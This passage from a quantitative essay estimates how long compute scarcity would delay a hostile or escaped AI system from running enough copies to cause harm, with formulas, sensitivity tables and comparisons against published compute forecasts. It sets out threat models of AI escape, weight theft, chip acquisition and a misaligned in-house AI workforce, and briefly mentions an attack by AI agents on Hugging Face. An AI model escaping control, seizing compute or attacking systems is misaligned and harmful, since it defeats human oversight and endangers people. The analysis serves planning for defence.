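| 100 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 900 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the defender still misses most of what the attacker finds. Once the defender has found half the flaws, further increases help the defender. This turning point is the same whatever the ratio between the two sides. If the number of copies grew 7.5-fold a year and discoveries rose in proportion, the defender in this example would go from finding 100 flaws to finding all 1,000 in 14 months. The attacker would be strongest after about ten months.

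Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can concentrate its forces on gaps in the defender's line until the defending army is large enough to cover the whole border. They suggest that France might have fared better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because cost was one reason France did not extend its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border.

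The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover every weak point, which they can't always do. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. Nine per cent of the missiles get through, which is about one missile in an attack of 10 but 90 in an attack of 1,000, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. Firing enough interceptors to block every path is probably impossible, because they would get in one another's way.

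These models are idealised, and the software one leaves out two factors. Developers keep writing new code with new flaws, so defenders may never find them all. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender.

The software model also assumes that a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings on models that anyone can download, includes an October 2026 test of this assumption. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The developers had already fixed the flaws, but users had not yet received the fixes.

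### Defenders who are busy or slow

Most of the defenders' chips are doing other work. If they use only a fraction d of their compute for defence, and the hostile system uses all of its compute for the attack, the ratio becomes

N_h / N_d = s_h / (d × s_d)

If a hostile system has 1 per cent of the world's compute and defenders use all the rest, the defenders can run 99 times as many copies. If defenders use only 1 per cent of their compute, the two sides are about equal. If they use 0.1 per cent, the hostile system outnumbers them about ten to one. The hostile system may not be able to commit all its copies either, since some may have to earn money.

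Moving chips to defence means taking them from paying customers. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In an emergency, companies could switch many of their chips to defence within days, but only after someone had recognised the emergency.

Slow adoption by defenders has a similar effect. If the compute needed per copy falls threefold a year and defenders use software that is L years out of date, the ratio of hostile to defending copies rises by a factor of 3^L. A two-year delay multiplies the ratio by nine, so a hostile system with 1 per cent of the compute has about 9 copies for every 100 defending copies.

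Nobody seems to have measured how long such delays are. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open releases who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. It also describes a case of fast adoption, in which Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM 5.3, to help defend itself against the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The critic calls this claim overstated.

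The law can slow defenders down too. Pilz and colleagues note that AI tools for defence may need permission to enter sensitive networks or to act without human approval, and that protecting people from manipulation could mean monitoring their private messages. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that the time available to defenders is shrinking. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets this warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful offensive AI out of the wrong hands.

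### Smaller hardware

As each copy needs less compute, running the same number of copies also takes fewer chips. Ten thousand copies at GPT-5's level now take about 1,700 H100-equivalents, which draw around 2 megawatts. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years they would take about 60 H100-equivalents and 75 kilowatts.

This leaves the ratio of copies unchanged but weakens one of the defenders' main advantages, which is that most AI runs in large data centres where someone can switch it off. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments oversee the largest computing clusters, because these determine both which models developers can train and how many copies they can run. They expect this to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Oversight of large clusters does less to prevent harms that need only a few thousand copies, once those copies fit on a small number of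 machines.

Some capable models already run on home hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for one consumer chip match the best models from up to a year earlier. Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of the analysis, puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for a top gaming chip that costs under $2,500. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

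Consumer chips make little difference to the total number of copies. A gaming chip can probably run fewer copies than an H100, so a million copies at GPT-5's level would take at least 170,000 gaming chips. Consumer chips matter mainly for harms that need few copies, because they greatly increase the number of people who could run the model.

### What leading developers gain first

So far both sides have had equally good models, but the leading developers get each improvement first. Pilz and colleagues describe how this works for the cost of training. The performance p of a model depends on the money i that a developer invests:

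p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. This has two results:

- **The access effect.** Reaching a given performance costs less each year, so more people can do it. Training a model to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
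- **The performance effect.** A given investment buys higher performance each year, for large and small developers alike, so those who spend the most keep their lead.

In a simple example, as training gets cheaper, a large company is the first to reach some dangerous capability, followed by a smaller company and eventually an individual. By then the large company has a much better model. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users, during which society can prepare.

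The same reasoning applies to running models. If inference becomes ten times more efficient, a developer that could run 1,000 copies of a model can run 10,000 of them, or 1,000 copies of a better model that needs ten times the compute. Defenders who run the better model may beat a hostile system that has as many copies. In contests where the better side takes most of the reward, a small advantage in quality can be enough to win.

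Pilz and colleagues also describe when the lead shrinks. Followers can catch up on tasks with a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful, though the leaders may still be able to run more or faster copies. Leading developers would also lose ground if they slowed down for safety reasons while others did not.

The argument assumes developers control their own models, which is its most serious weakness when applied to a takeover. If the hostile system is the leading developer's newest model, it has the advantage in quality, and defenders would have to rely on older models or another company's. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that advanced models may be hard to use for defence if they are hard to control.

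### How long the lead lasts

The lag between closed models, which only their developers can run, and open-weight models is a rough measure of the critical period. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

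The test was generous to open models, because it counted a model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of resampled scores. Requiring a strictly higher score gives a lag of six months. The capability gap averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cybersecurity skills, an area where a dangerous capability might appear early. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On a long simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released almost seven months before it. AISI trusts the short-task results more, because it has many more of those tasks, and the simulations had no active defenders.

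| What was compared | Date of finding | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests, models from 2025 | July 2026 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests, models from 2026 | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The real lag may be longer than Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't tune for, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the lag would be seven or eight months.

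The lag can also change suddenly. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity skill that AISI had seen, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model performed significantly below the most recent closed models.

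By the time an open model catches up, the capability is also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, based on the developers' advertised prices. Real costs may differ because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. At the central growth rate, the number of copies the world could run at that level of capability doubles in four months and triples in seven.

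The lag limits defenders' time only if the danger comes from a model that someone has to reproduce. If a hostile system escapes with the newest model's weights, or someone steals them, there is no lag.

Even when defenders get a head start, it adds little to the work their copies can do. In the worked example, defenders have 1 million copies on the day the hostile system begins. Starting four months earlier, with about half as many, would give them 240,000 extra copy-years, or 2.4 per cent of the 10 million copy-years they could complete in the following 18 months. The extra months help more with steps that additional copies can't speed up, such as testing a repair on working equipment, getting hospitals to install it, or passing a law.

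## Working out the years of protection

The formula for T needs a starting count of copies, a compute share, a threshold and a growth factor. The best-documented starting count is Epoch AI's median of 7 million eight-hour workers on OpenAI's inference chips in October 2025. The share is a guess of 1 per cent, which is about 4,800 H100-equivalents. Anthropic's 30,000 research agents probably use between 0.3 and 3 per cent of its chips, so a group of cooperating agents inside a developer might plausibly have this much. The hostile system then starts with

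N₀ = 0.01 × 7 million = 70,000 copies

If the threshold N* is 10,000, the system has seven times what it needs on the first day and T is zero. If N* is 1 million, it needs 14.3 times as many copies as it has. At the central growth factor of 7.5,

T = ln 14.3 / ln 7.5 = 2.66 / 2.01 = 1.3 years

If N* is 100 million, the shortfall is about 1,430-fold and T is 3.6 years. Other growth factors give:

| g | What it assumes | N* = 10,000 | N* = 1 million | N* = 100 million |
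|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | Slow case, borrowed from a price index | Already passed | 5.2 years | 14.2 years |
| 3 | Software improves threefold a year on a fixed set of chips | Already passed | 2.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 7.5 | Software improves threefold and the fleet grows 2.5-fold | Already passed | 1.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 | Software improves threefold and the fleet slightly more than triples | Already passed | 1.2 years | 3.2 years |
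| 25 | Software improves tenfold and the fleet grows 2.5-fold | Already passed | 0.8 years | 2.3 years |

The 25 is for a world in which AI systems do much of the research on AI, as in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*.

The 1.67 is the hardest to justify as a growth factor. It comes from Zhu's index of list prices, which fell 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, and e^0.51 is 1.67. A price index measures neither the compute a copy needs nor the number of chips, so this row only illustrates what would happen if progress were much slower than the other evidence suggests. Even this slow case is imprecise, because Zhu's 95 per cent interval for the annual fall runs from 0.11 to 0.89, which would put the wait for 1 million copies between 3 and 24 years.

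The table also holds g constant, which matters most for the long waits. If g is 7.5 for two years and 4 afterwards, reaching 100 million copies takes 4.3 years instead of 3.6. An Epoch AI projection reported by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues gives some reason to expect a slowdown. It puts the stock at about 200 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, ten times the stock at the end of 2025, which is growth of 2.15-fold a year. With threefold software gains, g would average about 6.5, and the two waits would be 1.4 and 3.9 years.

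### Which errors matter most

Writing N₀ out in full shows how each input affects the answer:

T = [ln N* − ln s − ln(C / c)] / ln g

The threshold, the share and the starting count all enter as logarithms, which the formula adds or subtracts before dividing by ln g. A tenfold error in any one of them therefore moves T by the same amount, ln 10 / ln g. This is 4.5 years at g = 1.67, 2.1 years at g = 3, 1.1 years at g = 7.5 and 1 year at g = 10. (T can't go below zero, so an error that shortens the wait may have a smaller effect.)

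If the true growth factor g is 3, using 10 instead cuts T by more than half, however large the shortfall is. For 100 million copies, that error shortens T by 3.4 years, while a threefold error in the threshold changes T by only about six months at g = 7.5. For errors of equal size, the growth factor therefore affects T the most.

But the errors are unlikely to be equally large, because the threshold is much less certain than the growth factor. The next table varies one input at a time from the central case (a threshold of 1 million copies, g = 7.5 and a wait of 1.3 years).

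| Input | Range | Years of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting count | 400,000 to 300 million | 2.7 to 0 |
| Compute share | 0.1 to 10 per cent | 2.5 to 0.2 |
| Threshold | 10,000 to 100 million | 0 to 3.6 |
| Growth factor | 4 to 30 | 1.9 to 0.8 |
| Growth factor, including the slow case | 1.67 to 30 | 5.2 to 0.8 |

The threshold affects the answer more than the growth factor g does, as long as g is at least 4. If g could be as low as 1.67, the growth factor matters more. No other input on this list can turn a wait of a year or two into one of more than five years, so people who expect long protection are mostly expecting slow growth, even if they don't describe it that way.

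### A smaller share and a dearer capability

An escaped system would probably control much less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's inference chips. At 0.01 per cent it has 48 H100-equivalents, or six ordinary eight-chip servers, and starts with 700 copies. A capability that needs 100 times as much compute per copy when it is new also cuts the start to 700 copies, even if the system keeps its 1 per cent share. At g = 7.5 the two changes have the same effect:

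| Case | N₀ | N* = 10,000 | N* = 1 million | N* = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 70,000 | Already passed | 1.3 years | 3.6 years |
| Share of 0.01 per cent | 700 | 1.3 years | 3.6 years | 5.9 years |
| Capability 100 times dearer | 700 | 1.3 years | 3.6 years | 5.9 years |
| Both | 7 | 3.6 years | 5.9 years | 8.2 years |

But after the first day, the two cases would probably diverge. The escaped system gets a g of 7.5 only if it keeps adding chips as fast as the world does. If it never gets more than its 48 chips, g is 3 and reaching 1 million copies takes 6.6 years. By then software would have to be about 1,400 times as efficient as at the start, which may be more than developers can achieve.

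A capability that starts out needing 100 times more compute per copy is likely to need much less soon afterwards, since Emberson and Roodman found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. If the compute per copy falls tenfold in the first year and threefold a year after that, the wait for 1 million copies is 3.0 years instead of 3.6. The higher starting requirement therefore adds less time than the table suggests, while a small share of the available compute adds more if the system has trouble getting chips.

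### Stating the uncertainty

A single figure such as 1.3 years implies far more knowledge than anyone has. A better method is to give each input a range, combine the ranges and report the spread.

Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the starting count runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, a factor of roughly 27 either way. No one has published intervals for the other two parts of the shortfall, the share and the threshold. A factor of 10 either way for the share and 100 either way for the threshold seem reasonable, though both are judgements.

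In base-10 logarithms, these factors are 1.44, 1 and 2. Adding them would give 4.4, which is too wide because all three inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, the usual method is to square them, add the squares and take the square root:

√(1.44² + 1² + 2²) = 2.66

The central shortfall is 14.3, or 1.155 in base-10 logarithms. The 90 per cent range is therefore 1.155 plus or minus 2.66, which corresponds to a shortfall between 0.03 and 6,500. A value below 1 means that the system has enough copies from the start. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the chance of this is about 24 per cent. Dividing by the logarithm of g gives:

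| g | Median wait | One chance in twenty that the wait is longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 7.5 | 1.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 30 | 0.8 years | 2.6 years |

The growth factors are in separate rows, following the approach Epoch AI took when it projected how many models will exceed a given amount of training compute. Epoch AI gave conservative and aggressive scenarios alongside its median projection, each with an 80 per cent interval for the inputs that didn't vary between scenarios. Readers can pick the scenario they believe and still see how uncertain the result is.

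Combining the rows into a single distribution requires weighting them. With half the weight on 7.5 and a quarter each on 4 and 30, the median wait is 1.2 years. The chance that the wait exceeds two years is about one in three, that it exceeds 4.8 years about one in twenty, and that it exceeds ten years less than one in a thousand. The last figure is not very reliable, because it depends on giving no weight to slower growth. Moving a tenth of the weight to g = 1.67 raises the chance of a ten-year wait to about one in forty.

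Some weight on the slow case seems right, though probably not much more than a tenth. The evidence on the kind of work that matters most is thin. For fixing faults in real software, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price fell 4.7-fold a year, but their 90 per cent interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half, and they say the data are consistent with no progress. Their interval for algorithmic efficiency on science questions is narrower, 1.5 to 6.8. Multiplying it by fleet growth of 2.5 gives a g of 3.8 to 17, and so a wait of 2.0 to 0.9 years for 1 million copies.

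A simulation can also estimate the uncertainty in T, with fewer assumptions about the shape of the errors. It draws one value for each input from its range, calculates T (recording zero if the system starts above the threshold) and repeats this several thousand times. The 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the results are the ones to report, because a few draws with g close to 1 give values of T in the centuries and make the average a poor summary.

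A simulation can also let g change from year to year and link inputs that tend to move together. For example, a more capable model may need more compute per copy, which lowers the starting count, but fewer copies, which lowers the threshold. If so, errors in the starting count and the threshold partly cancel, and treating them as independent makes the spread of results too wide.

### Mistakes in the calculation

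Most of the common mistakes leave a sign that a reader can check for.

- *Mixing prices with compute.* The sign is a count that moves when only a price has changed. According to Westenberg, in *Is Compute the New Oil?*, Amazon's cloud business raised the price of reserving an H100 for an hour from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October 2026. A count based on what a fixed budget can rent would have fallen 13 per cent, though the chips were as fast as before. A count based on the price of GPT-5.6 Luna would have risen fivefold when OpenAI cut that price by 80 per cent. Epoch AI expects a shortage to push up the price of using the best models while efficiency keeps improving, so prices and compute could move in opposite directions for some time.

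- *Using the yearly price fall as g.* This is a special case of the same mistake, and harder to notice because the answer looks plausible. Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly fall would give 2.8 years for 100 million copies, against 3.6 at the central rate. Thinner profit margins make this rate too high and the missing fleet growth makes it too low. The two errors partly cancel, but nothing guarantees that they will cancel next year.

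- *Counting hardware gains twice.* The sign is a separate factor for better chips alongside growth in H100-equivalents. It cuts the 3.6 years to 3.2. Doing the sum again in dollars is a good check, because the two versions should agree.

- *Starting the clock today.* Epoch AI's count is from October 2025, so a wait of 1.3 years for a GPT-5-level capability ends in early 2027. Someone who did the sum in October 2026 and counted from that day would get early 2028. The opposite error is to start the clock before the capability exists. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. On that evidence, the clock for a copy that can do an employee's whole job had not yet started. When it does, the fleet will be larger than it was in 2025 and N₀ should be larger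 too.

- *Holding the compute share constant.* An estimate that does this assumes that an escaped system never steals or rents more than its share of new chips. Suppose the system starts with 0.01 per cent and increases its share tenfold a year. Its copies then multiply 75-fold a year, and it reaches 1 million in 1.7 years instead of 3.6. If its share halves every year, the wait is 5.5 years.

- *Mixing eight-hour workers with copies that never stop.* Using the first unit for the start and the second for the threshold overstates the start threefold, which makes T about six and a half months too short at g = 7.5.

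Any share of compute must also specify which fleet it is a share of, because 1 per cent of OpenAI's inference chips is only about 0.03 per cent of the world's operating fleet, and the two fleets grow at different rates. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. If fourfold spending bought fourfold compute, a group of copies with a steady 1 per cent of such a company's compute would have a g of 12 and reach 1 million copies in 1.1 years. That pace could last a few years at most before chip production limited it.

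### What two years or ten years would allow

An estimate of T is mainly useful for ruling out plans that would take longer. Two years is roughly enough for measures that people already know how to carry out, such as tightening security around model weights, listing who operates the large clusters, rehearsing a shutdown, and testing models with budgets large enough to reveal what they can do. Ten years would leave time for work that might not succeed, including research on alignment problems with no known solution, training people to do that research, and negotiating a treaty and the means to verify it.

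Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. A gigawatt would power about 850,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run around 12 million copies at GPT-5's level if each H100-equivalent runs about 15, the rate used for the starting count of 7 million. So if T is two years, a government that wants to set conditions on the data centres that will matter has to set them for sites where construction has started or is about to start.

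A government could require every new AI chip to carry a lock that makes it useless to a thief. If protection lasts two years, the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year and no chips wear out, a rule that takes effect at once would cover 84 per cent of the fleet by the end. That falls to 60 per cent if designing the lock takes a year, and to zero if it takes two. If protection lasts ten years, the government could take five years to design the lock and still cover 99 per cent. Even a rule that takes effect at once would leave the original chips without locks. If software improvements triple the number of copies a chip can run each year, those chips could run nine times as many copies after two years as they did at the start.

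The formula can also roughly estimate how much a policy would lengthen T. In the central case, a tenfold cut in the share a hostile system could seize adds 1.1 years. Slowing the growth of the fleet from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year lowers g to 4.5, which adds about five months for a threshold of 1 million copies and 1.2 years for a threshold of 100 million. Better security therefore adds more time than slower growth when the threshold is low and about the same when it is high, and it costs much less than holding back the whole industry.

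Overestimating the years of protection does more harm than underestimating them. Planners who expect ten years and get two will have a half-negotiated treaty and unsecured data centres. The opposite mistake would mean spending money on hurried security work earlier than necessary. Measures that work without a compute shortage should come first, because there is roughly a one in four chance that the threshold will already have been passed when the capability appears.

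## Checking the result against published forecasts

No well-known forecast directly gives T, the years of protection, because none includes a threshold. The forecasts give either the number of agents that a future stock of chips could run, which helps to fix N₀, or a yearly growth rate, which can serve as g. The derivations of T below use the same three thresholds as before and, as in the central case, assume that the hostile system has 1 per cent of the chips on which one company runs its AI, or 0.03 per cent of the world's fleet.

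### A million copies at fifty times human speed

Romeo Dean wrote AI 2027's compute forecast in April 2025 to support a scenario of very fast AI progress. In Dean's summary, the leading company at the end of 2027 runs about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6 per cent of its compute, and each copy thinks 50 times as fast as a person. The calculation has four steps:

1. *The world's chips.* Chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories make 1.65 times as much chip area. The world's stock therefore grows about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Production of fast memory, and of the packaging that joins it to the processor, limits the pace.
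2. *The company's share.* The two or three largest developers each use 15 to 20 per cent of the stock, or 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents.
3. *The part that runs AI researchers.* This is the 6 per cent, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. Dean doubts that a company would go higher, because the AI researchers would then run short of chips for their experiments, which already take 35 per cent.
4. *Copies and speed.* Dean imagines an inference chip that the company designs itself, with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion weights fills 5 terabytes, and after a small reserve 11 terabytes remain for the text each copy is working on, enough for 440 copies. A thousand such chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. Spreading each model over ten chips gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, but only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total.

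Dean assumes that the company chooses a point between these extremes, and that its best model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027. The company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in the first quarter and 600,000 at 430 in the last. The summary's million copies at 500 words a second would produce 2.6 times as many tokens as the last quarter's copies. The quarterly figures are safer to use because Dean shows how they were calculated.

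At 430 tokens a second each, 600,000 copies produce 258 million tokens a second. OpenAI's inference chips could produce about 220 million tokens a second in October 2025, which was converted to 7 million eight-hour workers. The same conversion gives about 8.2 million workers for the 600,000 copies. One per cent of that is 82,000 copies, compared with 70,000 in the central case.

In Dean's figures, the compute for AI researchers rises 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters of 2027, and the best model shrinks to a fifth of its size while becoming more capable. Together these changes would allow at least 12.5 times as many copies of a fixed capability in nine months, which is a g of about 29. Total tokens rise only 3.7-fold because Dean uses much of the gain for speed. That growth requires software to improve far faster than anyone has measured, and Dean gets it by assuming that AI researchers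 speed up AI research fourfold at the start of 2027 and 2,000-fold by the end.

With those inputs, the hostile system reaches 1 million copies in about nine months and 100 million in 2.1 years. But a 1 per cent share fits the scenario badly, because the misaligned system in it is the company's own AI workforce. If that whole workforce, equivalent to 8 million workers, cooperates, it is already past the middle threshold on the first day. By then Dean's copies are also far more capable than the skilled people the thresholds are based on.

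### How the forecast has held up

Dean's chip forecast has been close, though perhaps a little low. It gives a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI first counted over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and later counted about 20 million. For the end of 2026, Dean forecasts 40 million, but the stock would reach 53 million if sales kept growing at the recent rate.

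Dean's forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027 could be too high or too low. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, projects 200 million at the end of 2028. It assumes that the stock doubles every nine months, which implies about 79 million at the end of 2027, a fifth below Dean's figure. But Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, well above Dean's 2.25-fold. Most of the difference comes from rapid growth in 2023.

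Computing power is also concentrating in a few companies faster than Dean expected. Dean forecast that the leading company would have about 9 per cent of the world's stock from mid-2025 to early 2026, but OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the operating fleet by the end of 2025.

The use of AI researchers looks slower. Dean expected the leading company to spend 4 per cent of its compute on them in 2026 and to run 300,000 copies by early 2027. Anthropic's 30,000 agents in August 2026 probably took less than 3 per cent of its chips, and reaching Dean's number by February would take a tenfold rise in six months. (Anthropic's figure covers only its most-used platform, so the true gap is smaller.)

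The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions for 2025 and judged that the measurable ones had come true at roughly two-thirds of the forecast pace. If that pace held, the 32 months between the scenario's publication and December 2027 would stretch to 48, and the events forecast for late 2027 would happen in the spring of 2029.

If AI capabilities arrive later than forecast but chips arrive on time, scarce compute protects people for less time. If the chip fleet grows 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year, a 16-month delay gives the dangerous system two to three times as many chips on its first day.

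### More agents than American workers

Epoch AI published its own projection, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), in October 2026. Li and Bye start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which they regard as the limit on chip production. They take the memory that manufacturers are likely to ship from 2025 to 2027, work out how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips it could equip, and multiply by the number of agents one chip can run at once.

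The full study, as summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run on the best models of late 2026. Li and Bye equate these with about 140 to 700 million full-time workers, because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. The number of agents exceeds that only in the upper part of the range, but the full-time equivalent exceeds it throughout.

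The comparison covers only hours, not the speed or quality of the work. It still agrees reasonably well with the count for GPT-5. At six eight-hour workers each, Dean's 100 million H100-equivalents would equal 600 million workers, towards the top of Li and Bye's range, and newer models probably need more compute per worker.

The same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents if it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, which is 11 to 58 times as many as with the most capable models. Together, these agents would work as many hours as 8 billion people.

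Taking 0.03 per cent of the workers gives 42,000 to 210,000 copies of the best models. Li and Bye give no growth factor, but at the central factor of 7.5 a year, it would take 0.8 to 1.6 years to reach 1 million copies and 3.1 to 3.9 years to reach 100 million. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the system would start at 2.4 million copies, already past the middle threshold of 1 million, and reach the high threshold of 100 million in 1.9 years. This protection begins at the end of 2027, when the hardware exists. Li and Bye warn that building data centres may delay the hardware's use, in which case the protection would begin later.

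Li and Bye also doubt that customers will want so many agents. The leading developers' revenues have been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. For developers to sell even 20 per cent of the new compute at today's prices, customers would have to spend between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion.

A reader objected that prices have been halving every quarter. Five more halvings would cut the revenue in Li and Bye's example to between $80 billion and $170 billion, which customers could easily afford. So a glut is likely only if prices fall slowly or demand responds weakly.

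### Growth rates of 25 and 10

Two other forecasts give growth rates but no reliable starting count. The usual source for a rate of about 25-fold a year is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought. The rate multiplies a tenfold yearly gain in inference efficiency by 2.5-fold yearly growth in the chips available for inference.

The factor of 2.5 agrees with the recent growth in chip sales, so the tenfold gain is more doubtful. If the tenfold gain is the yearly fall in price, the factor of 25 double counts in a way that the central estimate of 7.5 avoids. If it is a gain from software, it is possible but at the top of the plausible range.

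MacAskill and Moorhouse asked how fast AI research effort could grow, a question for which a loose rate matters little. Using that rate for T, however, shortens the central waits by more than a third.

In a 2026 paper, Google DeepMind researchers reportedly assume tenfold yearly growth. The newsletter ninzaverse gives a popular version of the argument, in which one AI copy becomes a hundred million after five years because the same money runs ten times as much AI each year. But five years of tenfold growth multiplies the number of copies by only 100,000, so reaching a hundred million would take 1,000 copies at the start, or eight years from a single copy.

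A system that starts with 1,000 copies and multiplies them tenfold each year (g = 10) reaches 10,000 copies in one year, 1 million in three and 100 million in five. But a system that rents chips on a fixed budget has a g closer to 4, so it would need five years to reach 1 million copies and 8.3 years to reach 100 million.

### Forecasters who expect a slowdown

Even Dean's fast forecast includes a slowdown after 2027. By then AI chips would use so much of the advanced factories' capacity that production growth would drop from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. With chips still improving 1.35-fold a year, the fleet would grow about 1.7-fold a year. If software kept improving threefold a year, g would be 5.1, and the wait would be 1.6 years for 1 million copies and 4.5 years for 100 million.

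Growth in the capacity to run agents may slow as well. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that this capacity had grown almost twice as fast as raw compute, which would give a g of 14 if it continued. The Russian news story *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports why Epoch AI expects slower growth. Most of the gain came from one change of chip generation, since a GB300 could serve eight times as many agents as the older H200. Epoch AI expects the next generation, Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, to bring only about a 2.2-fold gain. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and growth in the whole stock should fall towards that rate. Epoch AI's capacity estimate is also of potential output, and in a test with the open model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of what Epoch AI had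 calculated.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the boom has been using up advantages that existed before it. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could switch to AI chips quickly, but only once. The argument is sound, though the article's figure of a 1,000-fold rise in the supply of AI compute since the start of 2022 looks too high. Emberson's rate gives a rise of under 200-fold by the spring of 2026.

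Investors might also stop paying. Satariano and colleagues report that economists worry companies are spending faster than they can profit, as they did before the crashes that followed the railway and dot-com booms. So far there is little sign of a retreat. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118 per cent more than a year earlier. But all except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in, so the buildout depends more on lenders and shareholders than it did before.

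Analysts expect the five to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. If they spend about $790 billion in 2026, spending only $1 trillion in 2027 would be a 27 per cent rise. With chips improving 1.3-fold a year, purchases of compute would grow about 1.65-fold and the total fleet would roughly double in 2027. That gives a g of 6 and waits of 1.5 and 4.1 years. A sharp slowdown in spending growth therefore adds only a few months to the central estimate.

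Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends can continue until 2030. It lists the most credible reasons they might break: a change of mood among investors, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and automated research, which would speed up progress. Regulation has become somewhat more likely. Understanding AI reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, in an election where many candidates opposed data centres.

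Phil Trammell argues, in a July 2026 study that Epoch AI summarises, that even millions of automated researchers may make limited progress, because someone has to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. This would reduce the software part of g.

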